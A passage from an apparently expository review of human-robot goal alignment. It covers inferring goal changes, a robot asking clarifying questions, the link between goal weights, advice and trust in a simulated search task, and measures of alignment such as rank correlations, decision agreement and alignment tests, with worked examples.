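- **Last incorrect guess:** how much of the task has passed, as a percentage, when the robot is wrong for the final time.
- **Share of correct guesses:** the percentage of all steps at which the robot's guess is right.

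Suppose a task has 30 steps and the cook switches recipes after step 12. The robot guesses the first recipe correctly from step 6 to step 12. It guesses the new one correctly at step 15, is wrong from step 16 to step 18, and is right from step 19 on. Its first correct guess of the new recipe comes three steps after the switch, its last incorrect guess comes 60% of the way through the task, and it is right at 20 of the 30 steps, or 67%.

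The first correct guess can be lucky, as it was here, so the time of the last incorrect guess better indicates when the robot has settled on the new goal. But that measure depends on when the switch happens. If the cook changes recipe at step 27, even an excellent robot will make its last error about 90% of the way through. The share of correct guesses also includes the period before the switch, so a robot can score well by learning the first goal quickly, even if it learns the second slowly. To compare recovery fairly, researchers need to match the timing of the switches.

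When the simulated cook changed recipe, the new method's predictions settled on the right goal earlier than those of all three alternatives and were correct more often, whether or not the cook made mistakes. The new method had no such clear lead when the cook kept to one recipe. The new method and the adapted switching-goal learner both made their last incorrect prediction around the midpoint, earlier than the two fixed-goal methods.

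Ghose and colleagues also counted the extra steps each pair needed. A recipe combination took 28.7 steps on average without mistakes. A robot that was wrong every time could double that number. Their robot added few extra steps with any of the three kinds of cook.

No outside participants tested the method. Only one of the researchers worked with the physical robot, starting a berry smoothie and then switching to a fruit parfait. The robot soon detected the change and fetched suitable ingredients, while the adapted switching-goal learner did not catch up until the final step. This was a single demonstration, and the researcher announced each action aloud so that the system could recognise it. The simulations show that the method can follow a switch between listed recipes, but not how it performs when someone improvises a new dish or changes their mind more than once.

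### A new goal or something else?

People sometimes behave unexpectedly without changing their goal. A robot that wrongly infers a change may stop helping with what the person still wants.

A partner who seems to have changed goals may have made a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed volunteers animations of a character who needed keys to reach one of three gems. In one animation, the character wasted a key and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. The volunteers recognised the intended gem as soon as the character opened the wrong door. A standard model, which assumes that people plan well but act somewhat erratically, put more weight on another gem because the character could still reach that one without a key. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans and slips came much closer to the volunteers' judgements.

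A partner's next actions often help to distinguish a mistake from a change of goal. In another experiment, a character stacked letter blocks to spell "paer", then rearranged them to spell "pear". People usually correct a mistake but keep going if they have a new goal, so a robot could wait for another action or two before it changes its plans. Ghose and colleagues' robot does not wait, and it keeps the newest action when it revises its record. If a cook picks up the wrong ingredient, the robot could therefore briefly work toward the wrong recipe.

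Someone may also act on a false belief about how things work. A cook who turns the wrong knob on an unfamiliar stove is still following the same recipe. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) estimates such beliefs from behaviour, and in simulations and a study with 12 people it modelled users' intentions more accurately.

A change in the situation can interrupt a goal without replacing it. *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* models hospital staff who must handle emergencies as they arise, and tests the model on people controlling a simulated nurse. A nurse who leaves a routine round for an emergency will probably return to the round, so a robot should remember it while helping with the emergency.

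Sometimes the robot itself causes the change. In the hide-and-seek experiments in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, a hider who saw the robot took a detour, then resumed the original route. A robot that chased the hider kept provoking detours and misjudged where the hider was going. A better version moved out of sight and watched the hider return to the route. In tests with physical robots, where one of the researchers drove the hider, this version caught it in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than the chasing robot. But the method treats every detour as temporary because it assumes that the hider's plan never changes during a game. The problem is harder if the robot must also allow for real changes of plan.

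### When the robot should ask

In the search task, suppose a soldier with a health weight of 0.6 has been walking into buildings where the drone puts the chance of a threat at 50%. At the next such building, the soldier uses the vehicle. With both costs at 10, at least two explanations fit this change.

| | Expected loss without the vehicle | Expected loss with the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Health weight has risen to 0.8, threat still seems 50% | 4 | 2 |
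| Health weight is still 0.6, but the soldier has heard gunfire and puts the threat at 80% | 4.8 | 4 |

If the soldier's priorities have changed, the robot should recommend the vehicle at similar buildings all over town. If the soldier has heard gunfire, the robot should raise its estimate of the danger on that street and keep the goal weights unchanged. The soldier's choices on other streets might eventually show which explanation is right, but the soldier would need good advice before then, so the robot should ask whether the soldier wants to be more careful from now on or thinks this street is more dangerous than the scan indicates.

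*PACT* (2026) studies when a robot assistant should ask questions, and one of its comparison methods uses a similar rule. The method prompts a language model to ask "What is your true intent?" when the robot's predictions contradict each other, conflict with what it knows about the person, or leave it nothing reliable to act on. It also limits the number of questions per day. The soldier would be able to answer faster if the question named the two likely explanations.

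Asking questions also helps a robot settle on a goal sooner. In simulations of Ghose and colleagues' open-ended cooking system, where the person's goal stayed fixed, the robot made its last incorrect guess roughly 60% of the way through the task without questions and about 7% of the way through with them. But the system adds each answer to the person's stated preferences, so an old answer could mislead it after the person changes goals.

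Panagopoulos and colleagues handle changing goals by giving an operator's stated goal less weight as time passes. Operators drive a simulated robot around a disaster site and can click on a map to show where they are heading. The system initially gives the chosen destination a probability of 95%, lowers this steadily towards 35% over ten seconds, and then relies on the robot's movements again. The researchers tested the system with only four experienced operators. Ten seconds may suit someone driving between nearby destinations, but a soldier's answer about priorities should probably count for longer.

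## When does a difference in goals lead to different decisions?

A robot can misjudge the weight a soldier places on health and still give the advice the soldier wants. The search task offers only two actions at each building, so a difference in weights affects a decision only when it leads the robot and the soldier to favour different actions.

### The threshold for using the vehicle

Suppose an injury and a deployment of the vehicle each cost 10, as in the simulation by Bhat and colleagues. For an agent with a health weight of w, at a building where the chance of a threat is p, the expected losses are:

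without the vehicle: w × 10 × p

with the vehicle: (1 − w) × 10

The vehicle is the better choice when going without it would lose more. Dividing both losses by 10 × w gives a simple rule:

use the vehicle when p > (1 − w) / w

An agent with a weight of 0.8 prefers the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. The threshold reaches 100% at a weight of 0.5, so an agent with that weight or less never prefers the vehicle, even when a gunman is certain to be inside. This rule applies to each building separately, but the simulated robot also plans for the soldier's future trust, so its recommendation may sometimes differ.

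Two partners disagree when the chance of a threat falls between their thresholds.

| Health weights | Gap | Thresholds | They disagree when the chance of a threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 67% and 25% | between 25% and 67% |
| 0.1 and 0.45 | 0.35 | none below 100% | never |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.1 | none below 100%, and 82% | above 82% |

The distance between two partners' weights does not determine how often they disagree. The closest partners, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, fall on either side of 0.5 and disagree about the most dangerous buildings. The partners who are furthest apart, with weights of 0.1 and 0.45, never disagree because neither thinks the vehicle is worth the delay.

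How often partners disagree also depends on which threat levels come up. In the simulation, the scan readings peak at 10% for empty buildings and at 90% for buildings with a gunman. Beta(2, 10) and Beta(10, 2) distributions, respectively, would have those peaks. If the readings followed these distributions and 70% of the buildings had gunmen, partners with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would disagree at four or five buildings out of 40. Partners with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would disagree at about 17, although their weights differ by half as much.

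### How much a disagreement costs

Frequent disagreements can still lead to only small losses. Suppose a soldier with a weight of 0.55 follows the advice of a robot with a weight of 0.45 and enters a building without the vehicle. If the chance of a threat is 90%, the soldier's expected loss is 4.95, compared with 4.5 with the vehicle. Even if a gunman were certain to be inside, following the advice would add only 1 to the soldier's expected loss. By contrast, a soldier with a weight of 0.8 who follows a robot with a weight of 0.6 can lose up to 3.3 more than necessary at a single building.

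In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) define alignment by this kind of loss. They call a robot "ε-value aligned" if, in every situation, its behaviour gives the human an expected reward within ε of the best possible from there. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. They point out that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so two agents can have different rewards without being misaligned.

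By this definition, a robot with a weight of 0.1 is exactly aligned with a soldier whose weight is 0.45, as long as each building counts separately. Measuring decision agreement, the share of decisions on which both favour the same action, would also show no difference between them. Comparing their weights, however, would make them the worst-aligned pair in the table.

The weights still matter because the situation may change. If the penalty for an injury were 20 instead of 10, the soldier with a weight of 0.45 would want the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat was above 61%, while the robot with a weight of 0.1 would still never recommend it. Brown and colleagues define alignment for a particular environment, so a robot aligned in one town may not be aligned in another where injuries are more serious.

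### The simulated missions

Bhat and colleagues simulated missions with many combinations of human and robot health weights and recorded the person's trust at the end. Each building had a 30% chance of containing a threat in one set of missions and a 70% chance in another.

Final trust formed four regions, which broadly match the four pairings of a cautious or risk-taking person with a cautious or risk-taking robot. Trust could become very low when one partner was cautious and the other was not, especially at the higher threat level. Bhat and colleagues then fixed the weights for each region and varied the threat level. Trust increased when the weights were roughly aligned; otherwise, it stayed high while threats were rare and fell as threats became common. They conclude that misalignment reduces trust mainly when the task is risky.

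The threshold rule helps explain this pattern. A robot with a weight of 0.5 or less always recommends going in without the vehicle. To a soldier with a weight above 0.5, this advice looks wrong only when a gunman is inside, which happens at about three buildings in ten at the lower threat level and seven in ten at the higher one. The opposite pairing also gets worse as threats become more common, because a cautious robot recommends the vehicle more often when more scans show danger. A soldier with a weight below 0.5 would rather be injured than wait, so each of these recommendations counts as a failure, even if it prevents an injury.

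Bhat and colleagues also compared an adaptive robot with one that kept a health weight of 0.5. The adaptive robot began with an uninformed prior, so its first estimate of a person's weight was also 0.5. People with weights below 0.5 trusted the two robots about equally, because they were happy to go in unprotected. For people with weights above 0.5, the fixed robot's risky advice reduced trust, while the adaptive robot learned their preferences and kept their trust. With a simulated person whose weight was 0.7, trust in the fixed robot fell as threats became more common, but trust in the adaptive robot stayed much higher at every threat level.

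The adaptive robot's advantage depends on the fixed weight of the robot it is compared with. A robot with a fixed weight of 0.7 would recommend the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat was above 43%, so it would disagree with a soldier whose weight was 0.8 only when that chance was between 25% and 43%. The adaptive robot's advantage with cautious people would probably have been much smaller against that robot.

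### Why identical weights can still produce low trust

The robot chose its advice by expected outcomes, but the human judged it by what actually happened, so trust was low between simulated partners who were both extremely averse to risk. Suppose both partners have a health weight of 0.9 and there is a 30% chance that a building contains gunmen. The expected loss is 2.7 for going in without the vehicle and the loss is 1 for using it, so both prefer the vehicle. Over ten such buildings, on average, three will contain gunmen and seven will not.

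| | Loss with the vehicle | Loss without the vehicle | How the advice looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 7 empty buildings | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Each of 3 buildings with a gunman | 1 | 9 | Right |
| All 10 buildings | 10 | 27 | |

The advice saves the soldier 17 over the ten buildings, but 70% of the recommendations look wrong afterwards. The trust model adds a fixed amount after each success or failure, so a small waste of time counts as much as a serious injury. With Guo and Yang's illustrative amounts of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust would eventually settle at about 0.15.

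Judging advice in hindsight can also make a robot with different weights seem more trustworthy than one with the same weights. For any soldier with a health weight above 0.5, the vehicle was the right choice in hindsight if there was a gunman and the wrong one if there wasn't. A robot therefore makes the fewest apparent mistakes if it recommends the vehicle whenever a threat is more likely than not, as a robot with a health weight of two-thirds does. In the model, a soldier with a health weight of 0.9 would eventually trust that robot more than one that shared their weight.

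Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better by aligning only partly with an extremely risk-averse person. But in the example, a robot that gained trust by recommending against the vehicle would raise the soldier's expected loss, measured by the soldier's own standard, from 10 to 27.

### Which results depend on the trust model?

Bhat and colleagues programmed the simulated people to lose trust when advice turned out badly by their own reward functions. It largely follows from this rule that mismatched robots lose more trust when threats are common, and that cautious advice loses trust when most buildings are empty. The adaptive robot's advantage also depends on the rule. These results are useful predictions, but they are not evidence about how people behave.

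Bhat and colleagues took each simulated person's starting trust, and the effects of successes and failures on that trust, from participants in an earlier experiment, *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. These data make the size of the changes in trust more realistic, but they are not evidence that people judge advice the way the model assumes.

The earlier experiment offers some support for that assumption. Its 45 participants each searched 100 houses and rated their trust after every one. One representative participant's trust often rose when following the advice would have given the better result and fell when it would not. Across participants, the model's predictions of trust were typically off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some people's trust changed too rapidly to predict well, and others' trust stayed low throughout. The researchers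 did not estimate each participant's goal weights, so they could not test whether people judge advice by their own priorities.

Other experiments confirm that outcomes influence people's judgements, but in a more complicated way. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. The search-task model does not capture this difference, because in that model a failed recommendation has the same effect on trust whether or not the soldier followed it.

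People also give the odds some weight. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 participants about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure. But the average after a failure was still positive, so many people seem to have given some credit for a reasonable gamble.

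A soldier might similarly forgive a cautious recommendation at a building that turned out to be empty, especially since the trust-rating screen in the search task showed both the scan reading and what was inside. If so, trust between two cautious partners would fall less than the simulation predicts.

The claim that misalignment matters less at low risk still needs to be tested with people. Bhat and colleagues checked the simulation with an experiment in which 23 of the 40 sites contained threats, but they did not run a version with fewer threats for comparison.

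### Same goals, different beliefs

Two agents with the same reward function agree about which action has the best expected reward if they also hold the same beliefs and choose among the same actions, but otherwise they may disagree. Bhat and colleagues (2023) argue that matching the reward functions is enough to guarantee alignment in the search task because the human and the robot have the same set of actions. But the robot had information about threats that the human lacked, so the two could still put different values of p into the threshold rule and make different choices.

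Different beliefs can also mislead a robot about what someone wants. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly on a grid. The person prefers a path that leads off the left edge because they believe the robot will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. If the robot knows the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes the person knows this too, it will infer that the person values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's method lets the robot learn the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong, by scoring each path on both the reward collected so far and the person's estimate of the reward still to come.

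Sometimes no reward function works for both partners. In an example from *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor believes the reverse. The robot cannot act after it reaches either state, so it can earn a reward only for pressing a switch. A reward function that the supervisor thinks is correct will make the robot press the switch that leads to the unsafe state, and one that leads to safety will look wrong to the supervisor. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should try to infer which outcomes the person expects, instead of looking for a single "true" reward function.

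The search task avoids this problem because its rewards depend on injuries and delays, not on the actions themselves. A soldier who misjudges the danger can still correctly describe the trade-off between injuries and delays.

Partners with the same weights and the same information may also respond to risk differently. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.8 and therefore a threshold of 25%, and the scan shows a 20% chance of a threat. The robot recommends going in without the vehicle. If the soldier reacts to a 20% chance as though it were 30%, they will use the vehicle. A robot that assumes people maximise expected reward could mistake this choice for a sign of a higher health weight.

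Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They cite evidence that people overweight rare bad events and are especially averse to losses. In their preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, a method that accounted for these tendencies learned substantially better reward functions than one that assumed users maximise expected reward.

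### Same goals, different jobs

Partners with different jobs often have to do different things to serve the same goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. A robot that copied this goal literally would aim to get coffee for itself, but the person needs a robot that aims to get the person coffee. Similarly, in the search task, a robot that adopts the soldier's health weight must apply it to the soldier's health, not to damage to its own equipment.

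Their other example involves a person and a robot making office supplies. The person can make two items in total, while the robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A number θ describes how much the person values a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the person values paperclips slightly more, and the possible choices are worth:

| | Only paperclips | The same number of each | Only staples |
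|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Robot | 46.8 | 50 | 43.2 |

The person should make two paperclips, but the robot should make 50 of each item. The robot makes ten fewer items if it specialises, while the person makes two either way. The robot should make only paperclips when θ is above about 0.56. Both partners are pursuing the same reward, so a researcher who compared only what they made could wrongly conclude that their goals differ.

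Divided roles also make the person's behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose the robot starts out considering every value of θ equally likely and assumes the person makes whatever is most valuable. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips instead of choosing the better option. The person might do better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 immediately but could show the robot that the two items are worth nearly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving as though the robot weren't there is not, in general, the best way to teach it.

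Even when each partner knows what the other can do, a shared goal may leave several good ways to divide the work. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests software agents in a version of Overcooked in which one cook may be unable to handle vegetables, chop, carry plates or deliver dishes. Many joint plans earn similar rewards, so small differences in ability can lead to very different behaviour. Success therefore depends partly on shared conventions. For example, two fully capable cooks who want the same soup could both start chopping onions while neither fetches a plate.

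## How can alignment be measured from estimates, choices and predictions?

Researchers measure alignment by comparing the person and the robot on something such as their goal weights, rankings of outcomes or choices. A robot may attribute one set of weights to the person and act on another, so researchers also have to decide which set to compare with the person's actual weights. The robot understands the person's goals if its estimate is accurate, and shares them if the weights it acts on are close to the person's.

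### Distance between weights

With two goals, the simplest measure is the gap between the partners' health weights:

gap = |robot's health weight − person's health weight|

Before each mission, Bhat and colleagues asked participants to set a slider between saving health and saving time to show how much weight they gave each goal.

With more goals, researchers often use one of these:

mean squared error = average over the goals of (robot's weight − person's weight)²

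cosine similarity = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ × ‖w‖)

Here w′ and w are the robot's and the person's vectors of weights. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when both partners weight the goals in the same proportions.

A slider setting may not be on the same scale as the robot's weights. Suppose a soldier sets the slider to 0.6 for health and 0.4 for time, but gives an injury a penalty of 20 where the robot assumes 10. Health then counts for 0.6 × 20 = 12 in the soldier's choices, and time for 0.4 × 10 = 4. A robot that uses a penalty of 10 for both needs a health weight of 0.75 to match this three-to-one trade-off. The measured gap between the slider setting and the robot's weight is then 0.15, even though the robot has learned the soldier's trade-off exactly.

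Even on a common scale, two estimates equally close to a user's true weights can lead to different results. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) simulated a vehicle whose user cared equally about a short path and a smooth ride (a weight of 0.5 on each). It compared two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both had a mean squared error of 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The table shows how well the resulting paths scored under the user's own weights, where 1 is the best possible score.

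| Estimated weights (path length, smoothness) | First destination | Second destination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 |

Neither estimate is better in general. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that unless the two sets of weights match exactly, a cosine similarity close to 1 does not limit how much reward the person could lose in some task. To see how often this matters, they drew random weights for three simulated problems: driving near people, driving in traffic and serving drinks with a robot arm. On average, the correlation between cosine similarity and the reward the user received was only 0.41 to 0.45. They drew the estimates at random instead of training a robot, so the correlation could be different for a well-trained robot.

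### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the robot's choices, because the best option is still the best. Requiring the weights to sum to 1, as in the search task, removes this difference of scale.

Designers often add small rewards along the way to help a robot learn. This is called shaping, and it is harder to spot. Suppose a robot has to carry water to a mason ten metres away, and its designer adds a point for every metre forward and subtracts one for every metre back. Wandering back and forth earns nothing extra, and every completed delivery earns ten extra points in total, so the ranking of the ways to deliver the water doesn't change.

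The general form is:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential, Φ, is a score for each state (here, the number of metres covered), and γ is the discount factor. In the robot's total reward, the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. In a task that continues indefinitely with discounting, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all courses of action only if they have the same starting conditions. Otherwise, the remaining term can change the ranking.

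Comparing rewards step by step would wrongly show a large difference between the shaped and unshaped functions. Distance measures by Gleave and colleagues and by Wulfe and colleagues avoid this error by converting each function to a standard form in which the shaping cancels, then comparing the results in a way that ignores scale. But as Muslimani and colleagues point out, both measures need a known, correct reward function for comparison. Researchers have one in a simulation, but not for a soldier who has never written their goals down as a formula.

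### Rankings of goals

People may find it easier to put goals in order than to give each one a number. Kendall's rank correlation, a standard statistic, compares two such orders by checking every pair of goals:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ ranges from −1, when the robot's ranking of goals is the reverse of the person's, to 1, when the rankings are identical. Four goals form six pairs. If the robot swaps the person's top two goals and keeps the rest in order, five pairs are ranked the same way and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

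The measure does not reflect how much more one goal matters than another. Suppose the person's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the robot's are 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Both rank the goals in the same order, so τ is 1. But to give up one unit of the top goal, the person would need more than about 1.3 units of the second goal, while the robot would need more than about 31.

The opposite error can also occur, because τ can be −1 even when the weights are almost the same, as with 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 compared with 0.23, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The search task has only one pair of goals, so τ can show little more than whether both partners put the same goal first.

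### Rankings of outcomes

Muslimani and colleagues avoid some of these problems by ranking outcomes instead of goals. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a person and a reward function rank a set of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. It uses a version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as equal.

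In their example, a self-driving car's reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

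This measure requires a person's ranking of trajectories, which can be incomplete, but not a correct reward function. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect the measure, and neither does reward shaping as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions. The measure can also compare two reward functions with each other, which suits the search task because neither partner's reward function is defined as the correct one.

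Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. They used a simulation in which an agent looks for food and water on a small grid. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and picked which of two reward functions fitted it better.

| Information provided | Picked the function that trained better agents | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
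|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a chart of the rankings added | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvement is large for such a small study, but the "expert" ranking came from the simulation's own scoring rule, not from a person, whose preferences might be vague or inconsistent.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the coefficient, and 20% when they hadn't. These averages are rough because the two groups had only six and five people. Participants who saw the coefficient still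 changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly.

The coefficient depends heavily on which trajectories people rank. If all the trajectories show ordinary driving on an empty road, a reward function that penalizes crashes too little could get a perfect score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ widely, and in their grid simulation, scores from 12 such trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. The coefficient also weights every pair of trajectories equally, so the car that would accept a 10% chance of a crash gets the same 0.67 as one that ranks two almost equally good routes in the wrong order.

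Both studies were about designing a reward function before training an agent. To use the coefficient in the search task, researchers could ask soldiers to rank a dozen possible missions, such as one with no injuries and a ten-minute delay, and another with two injuries and no delay. The soldiers could do this before and after a mission, but repeating it after every building would be impractical.

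### Decision agreement

Decision agreement is easier to track because it uses choices people make anyway. If a soldier and a robot favour the same action at 30 of 40 buildings, their decision agreement is 75%. To calculate this properly, researchers need to know what the soldier would have done without advice.

Bhat and colleagues instead counted how often participants chose the recommended action after seeing the recommendation. This count includes people who disagreed but deferred to the robot. If trust, t, stays constant, their model of how people respond to advice gives:

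observed agreement = t + (1 − t) × independent agreement

Suppose the soldier and the robot would independently choose the same action at half the buildings. With a trust of 0.8, the soldier will follow the robot's advice at 90% of all the buildings. A researcher could easily mistake this for close alignment.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much deference could matter in the experiment with an uninformed prior. Participants followed the non-learner's advice at 28.2 of 40 sites on average, and their average trust in it was 0.42, which implies independent agreement of about 49%. Average trust in the adaptive robot was 0.65. With independent agreement still at 49%, that higher trust would have raised the number of agreements to about 33. The actual number was 35.6, so deference alone could explain almost two-thirds of the increase.

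That estimate assumes that people defer as the model predicts, but Bhat and colleagues suggest that they mostly didn't. Participants could see the drone's scan and the likely search times, which was usually enough to decide for themselves. Their choices were very similar with all three robots. If they mostly didn't defer, most of the extra agreements came from better-matched advice.

Researchers could settle the question by asking people for a choice before showing them the recommendation, as Yang and colleagues did in their picture-memory experiment. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so they might rely less on the robot.

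### Loss by the person's own standard

Agreement treats every disagreement as equally serious. To take the stakes into account, researchers can calculate what the person would lose by following the robot:

loss = person's expected reward from their own best action − person's expected reward from the robot's recommendation

Both terms use the person's weights. Suppose a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 gets advice from a robot with a weight of 0.6, and both costs are 10. At a building with a 30% chance of a threat, the robot recommends going in without the vehicle, which raises the soldier's expected loss from 2 to 2.4. At 60%, the same advice raises it from 2 to 4.8. Each case counts as one disagreement, but the increase in expected loss is seven times as large in the second.

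The calculation requires the person's weights, so any error in them carries into the result. It also requires choosing whose beliefs to use. If the soldier with a weight of 0.8 puts the chance of a threat at 10%, the robot's advice to take the vehicle seems to leave them 1.2 worse off. If the robot knows the chance is really 60%, the same advice leaves them 2.8 better off.

A low loss in one place may also be a poor predictor of the loss in another. In their three simulated problems, Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared each set of weights' performance in one setting with its performance in a related one. The average correlation was 0.80 for serving drinks but only 0.44 and 0.48 for the two driving problems. To know whether a robot will stay aligned in the next town, researchers therefore need to calculate the loss in several towns, or at least for a wide range of threat levels.

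### Predictions of what the person will do

A robot that knows someone's goals should be able to predict their choices. Researchers can set aside some of the person's decisions, ask the robot to predict them, and calculate:

prediction accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

Researchers can also use the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the robot gave to what the person did. If one robot gives a 60% chance that the soldier will use the vehicle and another gives 90%, both are correct when the soldier uses it, but their log-likelihoods for that decision are −0.51 and −0.11, so the more confident robot scores higher.

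Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that these measures need only the person's answers, not their true weights, which makes them practical for experiments with people. But the result depends on which choices researchers set aside for testing. If the soldier has a health weight of 0.8 and every test building has a threat level of 5% or 95%, a robot that estimates the weight at 0.55 will predict every choice correctly. At a threat level of 50%, it would wrongly expect the soldier to go in without the vehicle.

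Good predictions also don't show that the robot shares the person's goals. The non-adaptive learner, for instance, predicts the soldier's choices but keeps its own weights.

### A driving test for robots

Researchers may need to ask only a few questions if they choose them well. Brown and colleagues, who define alignment by the person's loss, describe a kind of "driver's test" that a human could give to any robot to find out whether it is aligned, without working out its exact reward function.

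In the search task, two questions might be enough. Suppose a soldier has a health weight of 0.8 and therefore wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. The tester asks what the robot would recommend at 20% and at 30%. If it recommends the vehicle only at 30%, its threshold must lie between those levels and its health weight between 0.77 and 0.83. Asking about a building with a 95% chance of a threat would add nothing, since a robot that passes the first two questions will always recommend the vehicle there.

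Brown and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks with several goals. A question asks the robot to choose between two courses of action, A and B, of which the human prefers B. The right answer means that:

w′ · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

In this formula, w′ is the robot's set of weights, and Φ now stands for how much of each feature a course of action contains. Each correct answer rules out some sets of weights. The tester can stop asking questions when every remaining set would lead to behaviour the human considers best.

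In one example, a robot crosses an island laid out as a grid. The human's reward is 50 for reaching the green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue one. Two questions are enough to check whether the robot's goals align with the human's: whether it would rather finish at the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it prefers white squares to blue ones.

The guarantee holds only if the robot reliably maximises some reward function that uses the same features as the human's. In the search task, a robot with a software fault might pass at 20% and 30% and still give bad advice at 95%. If the tester can only observe which action the robot picks, no number of correct answers proves exact alignment, because the robot might pick differently next time.

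The human's preferences may also be hard to measure. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built alignment tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories. With simulated human answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot with real human answers. This would be too low to certify a robot for dangerous work, but it could still help researchers find robots that need closer examination.

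A pass also applies only to the robot as it was during the test. An adaptive robot keeps changing its weights afterwards, so it would need to retake the test during the mission.

### Similar goals and similar behaviour

Comparing weights and comparing choices may capture two different parts of alignment. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman proposed four measures for when researchers can't directly observe a person's true reward function, and tested them in an experiment with people. Factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, produced two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's goals and weights are to the robot's. Policy alignment is how similarly the two would behave for a given reward function. Sanneman and Julie Shah also published the validation as *Validating metrics for reward alignment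 in human-autonomy teaming* (2023).

An earlier proposal, Sanneman and Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), shows how researchers can calculate scores of both kinds. It was designed to check how well a person understands a robot's goals. For the features, the person says which goals they think the robot has and which of them matter more. The score is:

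feature score = items on both lists / items on either list

Suppose a soldier thinks the robot cares about health and time, and more about health. The robot actually cares about health, time and saving the vehicle's battery, in that order. The soldier's list contains two goals and one comparison, while the robot's contains three goals and three comparisons. All three of the soldier's items are among the robot's six, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Like Kendall's correlation, this score uses only the order of the goals, so it doesn't drop if the soldier thinks the robot's health weight is 0.55 when it is really 0.95.

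For behaviour, the person predicts which of several trajectories the robot would prefer, and the score is the share they get right. They also demonstrate what they think the robot would consider the best course of action:

demonstration score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the demonstration) / best possible reward

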